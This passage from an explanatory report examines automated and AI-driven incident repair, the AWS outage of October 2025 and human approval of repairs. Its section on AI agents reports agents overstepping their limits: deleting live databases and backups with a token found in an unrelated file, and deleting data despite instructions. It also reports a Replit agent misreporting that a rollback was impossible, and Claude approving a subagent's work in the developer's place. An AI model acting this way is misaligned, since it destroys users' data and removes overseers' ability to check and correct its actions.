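The four tasks involving half-finished changes were the hardest, and checking let the agent complete only one of them. In that task, a cloud deployment, the agent saw that the new service already existed and went on to switch the traffic. In another, an interrupted operation left a lock file behind, and the agent had no permitted action for removing it. An envelope of permitted actions therefore needs to include actions for cleaning up after a failed repair as well as for making one.

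The third assumption, bounded risk, is the easiest to meet and provides the least protection. The proof above doesn't use it. Without a limit, a transaction could run for an hour while severity stayed high and the recorded state grew more outdated. But the limit counts commands, and a single command can drop a database. A limit on minutes or customers affected would be closer to what a company cares about.

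### AOI's gate between diagnosis and repair

*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates reading from writing more strictly. An Observer agent plans the investigation and decides when to attempt a repair, but it has no access to the running system. It sends questions to a Probe, which can only read, and repairs to an Executor, which can run only commands on an approved list. The Executor may ask for one more reading before it acts. A fourth agent condenses the results, and the Observer sees only the condensed version, so it may miss a detail that the fourth agent left out.

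Using GPT-4o-mini, AOI solved 53.8% of AIOpsLab's 13 mitigation problems, and Stratus solved 23.1% with the same model. Yang and colleagues credit AOI's gate, which they say prevents agents from attempting repairs before they finish the diagnosis. The gate may be part of the reason, but Stratus also limits its diagnosis agents to reading, and AOI differs from Stratus in other ways, including how it condenses evidence and remembers earlier steps. The comparison therefore can't show how much the gate contributed.

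A stronger model made more difference than the gate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.9% of the same problems with the benchmark's simple agent, which has no such separation. Training the Observer did not help with repair, as AOI's average success rate on seven mitigation problems with unfamiliar faults stayed at 14.3%. AOI also failed all three mitigation problems that Sonnet had failed. The argument for the gate is therefore that it limits harm, which these success rates do not measure.

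### Testing a plan before running it

Undo deals with a bad repair after it has happened. Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Adaptive Cloud Healing*, propose to reject bad repairs beforehand by simulating them. In their system, PASE, a language model writes a plan using typed actions such as restarting a service or rerouting traffic. A second model, trained on records of past repairs, predicts how each step would change the health of the system. The plan $\Pi$ then gets a score

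$$F(\Pi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_1 \cdot \text{Risk} + \lambda_2 \cdot \text{Severity}\right]$$

where Risk is the predicted danger of exceeding resource limits, Severity is how much of the fault should remain afterwards, and the two $\lambda$ values set their relative importance. PASE runs the plan only if the score exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it can ask for another plan or set the case aside.

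Tan and colleagues tested PASE on faults injected into OpenStack, a system for running clouds. When PASE executed plans without simulating them first, its safety score fell from 0.89 to 0.58, while recovery time hardly changed (76.5 seconds instead of 72.3). This suggests that simulation mainly prevents harmful plans rather than speeding up recovery, though the paper's list of metrics does not define the safety score. They claim in the abstract that PASE cuts recovery time by over 40%, but the averages they report, 72 seconds for PASE and 85 to 115 for the other methods, give a reduction of 15% to 37%.

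The larger difficulty is that a model trained on past repairs is weakest on new faults. When Tan and colleagues introduced an unfamiliar fault, PASE's success rate started at 40% and took about 15 attempts to pass 80%. Few companies would accept 15 outages to train a system. A restart of the payment service might also pass the simulation, because memory use would fall, unless the simulation ran long enough for the cache to fill again.

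Testing the repair on a copy avoids some of these problems. According to Eshun and colleagues, a Databricks product released as a preview in 2026 tests its fixes on cloned data in an isolated environment before a user approves them. A copy shows what the real software does, including behavior no model has learned, but the company has to pay for it, and it won't reproduce the traffic of a busy day.

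### Agents that correct other agents

A repair system made of several agents can itself fail, because the agents may call one another in circles or keep using a tool that has stopped working. *ResonAct* (Chintada, Gantyat and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate system that watches a group of agents and corrects them as they work. The tests used sales orders and everyday tasks in consumer apps, not infrastructure, but groups of repair agents could fail in the same ways.

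ResonAct turns the agents' activity into a few running measurements. One of them, the loop index, is

$$L = \frac{\text{calls to agents that have already been called}}{\text{all calls to agents}}$$

If a measurement stays beyond its limit for several checks in a row, a language model examines the evidence and suggests what is wrong. ResonAct then adds advice to the affected agent's next prompt, such as to use another tool or stop retrying. It can't interrupt an answer that a model has already begun.

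The measurements take little compute, but they can flag normal work as failure. An agent that checks the stock of five products by calling the inventory agent five times has a loop index of 4/5, although every call was necessary. In the tests, ResonAct wrongly flagged between 42% and 73% of the healthy runs. The worst case was the consumer-app benchmark AppWorld with the Granite model, where ResonAct caught every failure but, judging by its figures, flagged about 94% of all runs.

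The corrections still helped overall. On 600 sales requests, the share of tasks completed rose from 73.7% to 83.7% with one small model and from 80.8% to 88.0% with another. On AppWorld, the gains were about five percentage points, from low starting scores of 2.0% and 11.3%. The false alarms probably did limited harm because ResonAct only gives advice. If it could stop an agent during a database repair, a false alarm could leave the database in the half-finished state that the agents in UndoBench found hardest to recover from.

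IBM, where most of the researchers work, has connected ResonAct to its commercial agent platform as a technical preview. For now the preview only detects loops and failing tools. The researchers plan to test the corrections in a controlled evaluation, then use evidence from pilot customers to decide what safeguards they need.

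## What happens when automated repair makes things worse?

Automated repair can turn a small fault into an outage that lasts for hours. The programs that keep a service running can delete its records, replace its servers and redirect its traffic, and they act just as quickly when they are wrong. The best-documented example is Amazon's outage of October 2025, in which several layers of automation failed in turn. AI agents have also deleted live databases, though nobody had asked them to repair anything.

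### How Amazon's automation emptied a DNS record

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs a database service called DynamoDB, on which many of its other services depend. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs in AWS's Northern Virginia region could no longer find DynamoDB's network address. The resulting outage lasted more than 14 hours and disrupted products including Zoom, Ticketmaster and smart mattresses, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

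DynamoDB sits behind a large and changing set of load balancers, which spread requests among servers. Hundreds of thousands of DNS records have to point to the right load balancers, so AWS automated the updates. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two programs. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers each record should point to. The DNS Enactor applies the plans. AWS runs three independent copies of it in separate groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one fails.

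An Enactor checks that its plan is newer than the one in force, but only once, before it starts work on the records. On 19 October, one Enactor worked so slowly that its check went out of date. With invented plan numbers, the sequence was as follows:

1. One Enactor checked plan 100 and began to apply it, but unusual delays forced it to retry several records.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied plan 110 to every record.
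3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record for the region and overwrote plan 110 with plan 100.
4. The fast Enactor had finished and was deleting plans much older than its own. It deleted plan 100, which removed every address from the main record.

Let $v$ be the number of the slow Enactor's plan and $c(t)$ the number of the plan in force at time $t$. The Enactor made its check at $t_0$ and wrote the record at $t_1$, and in between the comparison had reversed:

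$$v > c(t_0) \quad\text{but}\quad v < c(t_1)$$

To prevent this, the check and the write have to happen together.

Each Enactor had done its normal job. One applied a plan that had passed its check and the other deleted old plans, but together these actions caused the damage. The empty record also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so the automation couldn't repair the error it had caused. Engineers traced the outage to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and had restored the records by 2:25.

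Until then, the automation had been doing routine maintenance, not responding to an incident. Automated recovery played a larger part in what followed.

### Recoveries that set off new failures

EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, could not start new ones even after DynamoDB came back. A management program must hold a lease on a physical server before it can place a new virtual machine there, and it keeps the lease through regular checks that depend on DynamoDB. The leases gradually expired during the outage. At 2:25 a.m., these programs began trying to renew them across the whole region.

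In a simplified model, $N$ servers are waiting, the managers can process $r$ of them a second, and each attempt expires after $T$ seconds. Attempts near the end of the queue then fail whenever

$$\frac{N}{r} > T$$

Each failed attempt led to another, which kept the queue long. The managers were busy but made no progress, which AWS calls "congestive collapse." The retries in the payment incident overload a service in the same way.

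AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers tried several remedies, then limited the incoming work and, at 4:14, began restarting selected managers. The restarts cleared the queues, and by 5:28 the managers held leases on every server.

EC2 could now start virtual machines, but a backlog delayed their network settings. Health checks on AWS's load balancers therefore failed even where the machines behind them were healthy. The automation took those machines out of service, then put them back when the next check passed. This switching overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity.

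Failover helps when the capacity it removes is really broken. If that capacity is healthy, the remaining machines have to carry its traffic for no reason. Suppose $n$ equal zones each run at a share $u$ of their capacity. Losing one raises the load on the others to

$$u' = u \times \frac{n}{n-1}$$

If three zones are each running at 70% of capacity, a false alarm that takes one out of service overloads the other two, pushing them to 105%. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., but engineers did not switch off the automatic failover until 9:36. Switching it off brought the healthy machines back into service and ended the connection errors. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover.

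### Repairers that depend on what has broken

Redshift, the AWS service for analysing large amounts of data, took longest to recover. Its automation replaces a server whose credentials have expired. During the outage, many credentials expired because nothing could refresh them, so the automation began replacing the servers. But each replacement needed a new EC2 machine, and EC2 couldn't start any. The affected systems got stuck halfway through the repair and could not answer queries. Engineers stopped the backlog of repairs from growing at 6:45 a.m., but they did not restore the last systems until 4:05 the next morning, more than 25 hours after DynamoDB had recovered.

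A tool like this can appear reliable and still fail whenever it is needed. Suppose a service works 99.9% of the time, and its repairer never fails on its own but cannot run without the service. Then

$$P(\text{repairer works}) = 99.9\% \quad\text{but}\quad P(\text{repairer works} \mid \text{service down}) = 0$$

AWS's engineers knew about this danger and had designed the DNS Enactor to depend on as little as possible, so that it could help with recovery in any situation. It failed for a different reason. Some of their other internal tools were less independent, and the engineers had to repair these before they could finish restoring DynamoDB.

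Circular dependence can also affect an AI repairer. Anthropic's Alex Palcuie, who repairs the system that runs Claude, told QCon London (2026) that he now turns to Claude before he opens a dashboard. If Claude stops answering, he can still open the dashboard, but a service that relied entirely on Claude for recovery would need another way to restart.

A repair agent is harder to catch when its underlying model gets worse than when the model stops working. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of three infrastructure bugs that intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. Anthropic was describing its users' experience, not failed repairs, but a repair agent that used Claude in those weeks could have passed every health check while making worse decisions.

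A company can keep a second model from another supplier as a backup, but this helps only if the two models don't share infrastructure with each other or with the service they repair. The October AWS outage took ChatGPT offline, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. A company that relied on ChatGPT to repair its services on AWS could have lost both at once.

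### AI agents with write access

The same Financial Times article reports the case that comes closest to a failed repair by an AI agent, though Amazon disputes the article's account. In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption that followed lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening.

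Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The disruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The newspaper had also reported a second incident involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that the second incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

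Much of both accounts can be true. Excessive permissions explain how Kiro could delete the environment but not why it did, which Amazon's reply does not address. A person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but that doesn't show a person would have been as likely to. Employees told the Financial Times that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, though The Stack points out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer.

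At PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, an AI agent attempted a repair that nobody had requested. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident of 24 April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found mismatched credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched for an access token, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. In nine seconds, the agent used it to delete the live database and the backups stored in the same volume.

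The next morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway, the company that hosted the database, later recovered the data. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company's dashboard already waited 48 hours before deleting anything, but the agent had used an older route that deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that route. Crane complains that Railway's tokens could not be restricted to particular tasks. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but admits the process for creating one did not make the choice clear.

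When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This explanation is plausible, but it is weak evidence because a language model composes it afterwards and may be wrong about what caused the action. The record of the deletion request is more reliable, and it shows that the agent acted on a mistaken idea before anyone could object. An engineer might have made the same mistake, but would probably have taken longer and might have noticed it before deleting anything.

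In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. SaaStr says that after nine days the agent deleted a database holding records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The agent had been told repeatedly not to change anything, but it deleted the database after some queries returned no results. The app used one database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realized.

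The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data for good. A self-healing system that made this mistake would give up on a repair that was available.

The Stack is more sceptical, noting that Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, that the "production" system was a project he had put together in days, and that Replit's documentation described the rollback feature. These are fair objections to treating the case as a corporate disaster, but the agent was still wrong to delete the data and gave wrong advice about how to recover it. Replit has since begun to separate test databases from live ones automatically.

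### Hochstein's argument about complex automation

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures on his blog, Surfing Complexity, expects worse incidents as AI agents take over on-call work. His argument grew out of an earlier post, *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail*. He suggests there that once a system is fairly reliable, most major incidents will involve either a person's attempt to fix a minor problem or unexpected behavior in a part whose main purpose was to improve reliability.

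He gives three examples from AWS. In 2012, a program that monitored the health of storage servers had a memory leak. In 2015, healthy DynamoDB storage servers took themselves out of service, following a procedure presumably meant to tolerate faults. In 2017, somebody investigating a slow billing system set off an outage of S3, AWS's file storage. The October 2025 outage also fits the conjecture, as does a four-hour outage at OpenAI in December 2024, when a new telemetry service overwhelmed the systems that control the company's Kubernetes clusters (Willison, 2024).

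Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (2025) gives a reason to expect more cases where automated repair makes things worse. Engineers respond to reliability problems by adding automation, which makes the system more complex. The added complexity makes it harder for operators to work out what the system is doing and why, and it creates new ways for the system to fail.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) applies this to AI agents. He cites Ashby's law, a principle from control theory, which implies that a controller must be more complex to handle more kinds of situations. An agent is far more complex than a restart rule, so it can handle many more situations, but its behavior is also harder to predict. Hochstein adds that agents can pursue a goal in ways no colleague would, and cites the security incident in which OpenAI's agents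 broke into Hugging Face.

Hochstein is responding to Boris Tane, who founded a company on the idea that agents should answer alarms first and call a person only when they get stuck. Hochstein accepts that this will work in many cases. He worries about incidents in which the agent doesn't stop, but tries a repair, makes matters worse and tries again. By the time people join in, they have to solve a problem that was too hard for the agent and also understand everything it has changed. They may even have to work against the agent if it keeps reversing their changes.

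The October outage supports part of this argument. Engineers had to deal with states their own automation had created, including one for which they had no procedure, and they had to switch off a failover that was doing harm. The incidents with AI agents support it less well. At PocketOS, the damage came from a single deletion, and nobody had to fight the agent. Abdelwahab says that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make it worse, but he gives no example beyond that case. Stratus did keep trying in the SREGym benchmark, but its extra attempts often succeeded. Hochstein's prediction also has no date or frequency, so one spectacular incident would confirm it even if agents had prevented hundreds of others.

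### The failures nobody counts

Public incident reports can't show whether automation causes more outages than it prevents, because they leave out its successes. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when a failure has broad and significant effects on customers, so it publishes nothing when its automation removes a broken load balancer without anyone noticing.

*Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) reports that in April 2018, automated repair at Facebook fixed 99.7% of failures in the switches that connect racks of servers, 99.5% of those in the next layer of switches, and 75% of those in core network devices. Technicians handled the rest. These figures cover one month and mostly routine faults, and they don't show how many failures the automation caused.

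Automation can therefore play a part in most major outages and still be worth having. The figures in this example are invented:

| | People repair everything | Automation repairs most faults |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Faults that people must repair | 1,000 | 10 |
| Share of those that become major outages | 1% | 10%, because they are harder |
| Major outages from those faults | 10 | 1 |
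| Major outages caused by automation | 0 | 2 |
| All major outages | 10 | 3 |

With automation, the company has three major outages, seven fewer than before, although automation causes two of them, as Hochstein's conjecture would predict. The company would be worse off, however, if each outage caused by automation did more than four and a half times as much damage as each of the others.

The same repair program often runs in many places and can fail in all of them. After the October outage, AWS disabled its DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw. It had turned automatic failover for the load balancers back on that same afternoon. Hochstein doesn't recommend removing such systems. He argues in Surfing Complexity's *Dijkstra never took a biology course* (2025) that systems become more reliable by adding features that also make them more complex.

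People cause outages too, as the S3 failure of 2017 shows. Surfing Complexity's *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* points out that people make rare changes with less mature tools and less experience. An emergency repair is often a rare change, and a tired engineer may have to make it at night. A fair comparison of people and agents would give both the same permissions and incidents of similar difficulty, then count harmful changes per hundred repairs. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the company's public reply gives no figures. DualLane's error rate would also be easier to interpret alongside a rate for engineers doing the same work.

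The number of incidents involving agents will probably rise whether or not the agents become more reliable. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* (2026) reports a survey by Bob Laliberte, an analyst at TheCube Research, that asked 330 IT professionals how they use AI to run networks. In May 2026, 28.5% chose autonomous actions, up from about 20% in his earlier surveys. If the rate of incidents per user stayed the same, that increase alone would produce about 40% more incidents.

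## Does human approval keep automated repair under control?

Human approval stops some bad repairs, but people often approve a wrong one even after looking at the evidence against it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment in which 18 of 42 people accepted a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid, while 13 of the 14 people who worked without the aid got the diagnosis right. Approval also delays good repairs, and engineers who mostly approve repairs get less practice at making them. Human approval is most useful for the few repairs that nobody can undo.

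### What an approver can catch

In the payment incident, an L3 system proposes a rollback from release 42 to release 41 and waits for the on-call engineer to approve it. The engineer may know something that isn't in the system's data, for instance that checkout now depends on release 42. An engineer can also notice that a repair is out of proportion to the problem. If PocketOS's agent had needed permission to delete a storage volume to fix mismatched credentials, almost anyone would have refused.

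An approver only sees the repairs a system proposes, so approval can't help when the system misses a fault. The approver also has to understand the repair. In his talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, J. Paul Reed, who manages incident response at the financial company Chime, retells another responder's story about a team that used AI in the middle of an incident. The team asked it to copy a feature from a Java program into one written in Go, a language they barely knew. They struggled to review the code, and releasing it caused a second incident. Reed thinks this made the whole episode two to three times longer, though he admits he can't prove it.

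The request for approval also has to reach a person. In another of Reed's stories, a developer told Claude to ask for confirmation before changing a phrase. Claude gave the job to a second agent and then approved that agent's work on the developer's behalf. An instruction in a prompt is therefore a weak safeguard, and ordinary software should block the action until a person approves it.

A request that only asks "Roll back the payment service?" gives the engineer nothing to judge. A useful one covers four things:

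| The approver needs | In the payment incident |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Memory use has climbed since release 42, while the number of distinct orders has stayed flat, with a link to each query |
| Alternatives | A surge of shoppers, which the flat order count makes unlikely; a restart, which would only postpone the problem |
| Expected effect | Response times return to normal and the queue of delayed payments starts to shrink |
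| The way back | Restore release 42 from its saved configuration |

The evidence has to be quick to check. *Log-Insight* (2026) presents a diagnosis system of the same name that lists the raw figures behind each hypothesis. A report might show that a particular server address appears in 15.3% of the error logs and in none of the logs of successful requests. Engineers can confirm such a figure with their own database query in under 30 seconds, and they said this was the main reason they were willing to act on the reports.

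A persuasive explanation without such figures can make matters worse. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when an answer is much easier to check than to work out. This is often true of diagnoses. The agent that traced the failing cart service to inventory needed 31 steps, but an engineer could have tested its answer with one query about inventory's traffic. The review also reports that people rely less on bad advice if they have to decide for themselves before seeing the advice. An on-call engineer could write down a first guess before opening the agent's diagnosis, though few will want to during an incident at night.

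### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) set out the main objection to this kind of supervision in *Ironies of Automation*. She was writing about factories and cockpits, where computers handled routine control and people stood by for emergencies. She observed that designers often automated a task because they thought people were unreliable, then left people to handle whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which usually meant the hardest cases.

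Automation also removes the practice that would prepare people for the incidents it cannot solve. Suppose six on-call engineers share 60 incidents a year, or ten each. If a self-healing system repairs 54 of them, each engineer handles only one a year, which the system could not solve. Bainbridge argued that people develop the knowledge needed for such work only through use and feedback, and find it harder to recall when they rarely use it. The first supervisors can rely on skills they gained before the automation arrived, but their successors never had the chance to gain them.

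People who take over suddenly, such as an engineer woken by an alarm, also have no time to learn what the system is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing.

A person cannot be relied on to watch the automation and step in when it goes wrong. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Requiring approval avoids this problem because each request draws the person's attention. But if a company uses a computer because it can weigh more information faster than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge thought a supervisor could at best judge whether a decision looked acceptable.

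### What people do with wrong advice

Manzey and colleagues studied a task very close to approving a repair. They trained 56 engineering students to look after a simulated spacecraft life-support system whose valves could leak, block or stick and whose sensors could fail. The students had to find the cause of each fault and order the right repair. One group of 14 worked without help. A second group received a diagnosis from an automated aid, and a third also received a list of recommended actions. For the fourth, the aid carried out the whole repair once the student approved it, as at L3.

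The researchers warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly before getting one wrong. Six students accepted the wrong diagnosis in the second group, seven in the third and five in the fourth. These differences are too small to mean anything.

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see the error. Students who noticed the error had spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it had kept to their usual pace. So a log showing that an engineer opened the evidence doesn't prove that the engineer took it in. Students who approved the diagnosis also tended to skip the most laborious check, intervening in the system to tell two similar faults apart.

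The aid still did more good than harm. It raised correct diagnoses to about 100% when it was right, compared with about 91% in the group without help. If it had been wrong in a share $q$ of cases, and students had always accepted 43% of its errors, their accuracy would have stayed above that of the unaided group as long as

$$1 - 0.43q > 0.91$$

which holds until the aid is wrong about 21% of the time. People would probably check more carefully if an aid failed that often. But this compares people who have an aid with people who don't. Against a machine that acts alone, approval by these students would have stopped 57% of the wrong repairs and let the rest through.

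A NASA-funded study shows that people also miss events that an aid fails to announce. In *Automation*, Skitka had 80 students fly simulated flights. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the researchers had told them the instruments were always right. Here too, the students with the aid performed better overall.

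All these participants were students in a laboratory, who had no customers and had known the system for only hours. On-call engineers know their systems far better, but they may be tired and under pressure. Bad advice can mislead professionals too. Reed cites a 2025 study by the safety researcher David Woods and others, in which nurses performed 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. Reed doesn't explain how performance can fall by more than 100%, so the sizes of these effects are hard to interpret. The nurses coped better with bad advice when the AI gave only its explanation and they drew their own conclusions.

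Adding a second approver may not help much. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews missed events and followed wrong instructions as often as people working alone. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempts to create that feeling had no significant effect. Putting an engineer's name on every approval may therefore not make the engineer more careful.

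Manzey and colleagues also had all the students return to working by hand after two hours with the aid. Those who had carried out repairs themselves controlled the oxygen level considerably better than at the start, while those who had only approved repairs did slightly worse. The researchers call this evidence weak, and an earlier study with a similar task found an advantage for the most automated aid. The most likely explanation is that the approving group had missed two hours of practice, a small-scale example of what Bainbridge predicted.

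### Are engineers losing touch with their systems?

Some people in the industry think on-call engineers are already losing their knowledge of the systems they run. Great Circle (2026), an incident-management consultancy, argues that engineers gained this knowledge as a side effect of routine work such as deploying, tuning and looking into odd behavior. Its example is automatic scaling, which adds servers as demand grows and works so well that engineers stop thinking about it. When it one day starts so many servers at once that they overwhelm the database, the people who respond have not thought about scaling for years. AI takes over more kinds of work than earlier tools did, and more quickly.

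Anthropic's Palcuie calls this "the learning problem" and says he has not resolved it. He asks what an engineer has learned after approving a rollback that Claude suggested and that worked. He also worries about motivation, because small on-call teams used to fix the underlying faults so that the same alarm wouldn't wake them again. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026) reports a related concern, raised in a discussion among Uptime Labs, Chime and Rootly, that people may remain responsible for decisions they no longer have the expertise to make. Great Circle sells consulting and Uptime Labs builds training tools, so both have an interest in the warning, but Palcuie's employer sells the AI he is warning about.

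Others reply that engineers learned little from the work they are losing. A speaker at a 2025 conference of USENIX, a computing association, argued that responders spend their time navigating dashboards and documents instead of reasoning. The speaker wanted an agent to identify the service's owner, latest release and recent configuration changes within 30 seconds. In Google's *The One With Stephanie Hippo and Observability*, Hippo, an engineering director at Honeycomb, argues that AI can handle certain classes of incident, freeing engineers for new problems. Palcuie partly agrees. He calls on-call work a tax on people's sleep and relationships, and he would like engineers to spend the time preventing whole classes of failure. He also describes a colleague, two or three months into the job and not yet trained for on-call work, who used Claude to find a crash before Palcuie had finished reading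 two pages of logs.

It is unclear how much that colleague learned by finding the answer. Experiments on learning with AI have had conflicting results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews one by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which professional software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI help scored 17% lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster. Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite with 211 participants. Access to an AI assistant raised scores on a test taken without it by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later.

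How people used the AI may explain the difference. In both experiments, participants who asked it to explain things tended to keep what they had learned, unlike those who had it do the work. Participants chose how to use it, so the more capable ones may have asked better questions. Still, approving a finished repair is like having the AI do the work, while questioning the diagnosis is closer to asking for an explanation. Neither experiment involved incidents or lasted long enough to show how years of approving repairs would affect an experienced engineer.

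### The cost of waiting

If the payment rollback takes two minutes but the engineer needs 15 minutes to wake up, log in, read the diagnosis and approve it, the outage lasts 17 minutes after the diagnosis instead of two. If the shop takes 1,000 payments a minute and a fifth of them fail, 3,400 payments fail instead of 400. By Fox's formula, a service that fails every 1,000 hours would be available 99.97% of the time with approval and 99.997% without it.

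The wait is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes. Let $q$ be the chance that a proposed repair is wrong, $c$ the share of wrong repairs that the approver catches, $H$ the extra minutes of outage that a wrong repair causes and $W$ the wait. Leaving aside good repairs that the approver refuses by mistake, approval pays off when

$$q \times c \times H > W$$

If 5% of repairs are wrong and engineers catch 57% of those, as the students did, then a 15-minute wait for approval is worthwhile only if a wrong repair adds at least 525 minutes, or almost nine hours. A mistaken rollback that the system can undo in ten minutes falls far below that threshold, while a deleted customer database could exceed it many times over. An engineer at a desk during the day might answer in two minutes, which lowers the threshold to 70 minutes, so the same repair might need approval during the day but not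 at night.

Agents can shorten the wait by starting work when the alarm goes off. Palcuie says it can take him five to ten minutes to reach his computer, and by then Claude has the evidence ready. Hurrying the engineer would also shorten the wait, but Bainbridge points out that people are worse at solving problems under time pressure, so $c$ would probably fall along with $W$.

### When should people decide?

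A company can also move the human decision out of the incident:

| | Approve each repair | Approve a class of repairs in advance | Review repairs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a person decides | During the incident | Beforehand, in working hours | Later, from the records |
| Delay to the repair | Minutes, or longer at night | None | None |
| Can it stop a bad repair? | Yes, if the approver notices | Only if the conditions exclude it | No, but it can stop the next one |
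| Main weakness | A tired or hurried approver | Circumstances nobody foresaw | The harm is already done |
| Suitable for | Deleting data, switching over a master database | Restarts and rollbacks that the system can undo | Frequent repairs with small effects |

A great advantage of approving repairs in advance is that people decide while they are awake and have time to test the rule and ask the checkout team what it would break. For the payment service, they might allow a rollback by one release if the newer release is less than a day old and the database format has not changed. But they have to think of the right conditions. AWS's engineers had in effect approved the DNS Enactor's updates in advance, and they had not foreseen that one copy might run slowly enough for its check to go out of date.

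Some in the industry support this arrangement. Roy Illsley, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, expects companies to remove people from the loop because they slow everything down. Jonathan Lebert of the consultancy Booz Allen recommends keeping agents inside fixed workflows in which ordinary software validates and executes each action. A 2026 panel, summarized on the blog jedi.be, wanted people to keep control of decisions that are irreversible, affect customers or could breach a service agreement. Irreversibility is the most useful of these tests because the other two, taken literally, would cover nearly every serious incident, including the payment rollback.

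Reviewing repairs afterwards works best alongside approval in advance, because it shows whether the approved conditions were right. Reviewers should sample repairs that seemed to succeed as well as those that failed, since a restart that hides a growing leak counts as a success each time. They should also work from logs rather than memory, because the pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues sometimes remembered seeing warning signs that had not been there.

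One compromise is a veto, where the system announces a repair, waits perhaps two minutes and goes ahead unless somebody objects. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people using such an aid checked its diagnoses more thoroughly and took over better when it failed. However, the groups were under different time pressure, which makes the result hard to interpret. On a live service, a veto limits the delay, but it offers no protection if the engineer is still asleep when the two minutes run out.

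### Do practice drills help?

If automation deprives operators of practice, a company can restore some of it. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator. For software, Great Circle similarly recommends manual deployments at quiet times and exercises in which engineers have to investigate without AI tools. Such exercises might be a shock for some engineers. In a survey of software engineers, *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) found that most would not put AI-written code into production unreviewed, but that some would delay their work if the AI was unavailable until they could use it again.

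The best evidence for drills concerns the narrower skill of noticing when the automation is wrong. In earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues review, 21% to 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and those who had never seen the aid fail in training were more inclined to trust it without proper checks. Skitka and colleagues found that training about over-reliance made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but no less likely to miss events that the aid failed to flag. A useful drill would therefore include some confident but wrong recommendations. For faults that the system misses, adding a separate alarm would work better than asking people to be more watchful.

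There is less evidence that drills improve the handling of whole incidents. In Thoughtful Technologist's *The Root Cause of Never Learning*, former AWS engineer Adrian Hornsby says the same incidents keep happening, even though companies have spent a decade running game days, in which teams rehearse failures, and deliberately breaking their own systems. That is a fair criticism of drills as a way to prevent incidents, but the engineers who took part may still have responded better when one came. A company could test this by timing engineers on unfamiliar failures with and without recent practice.

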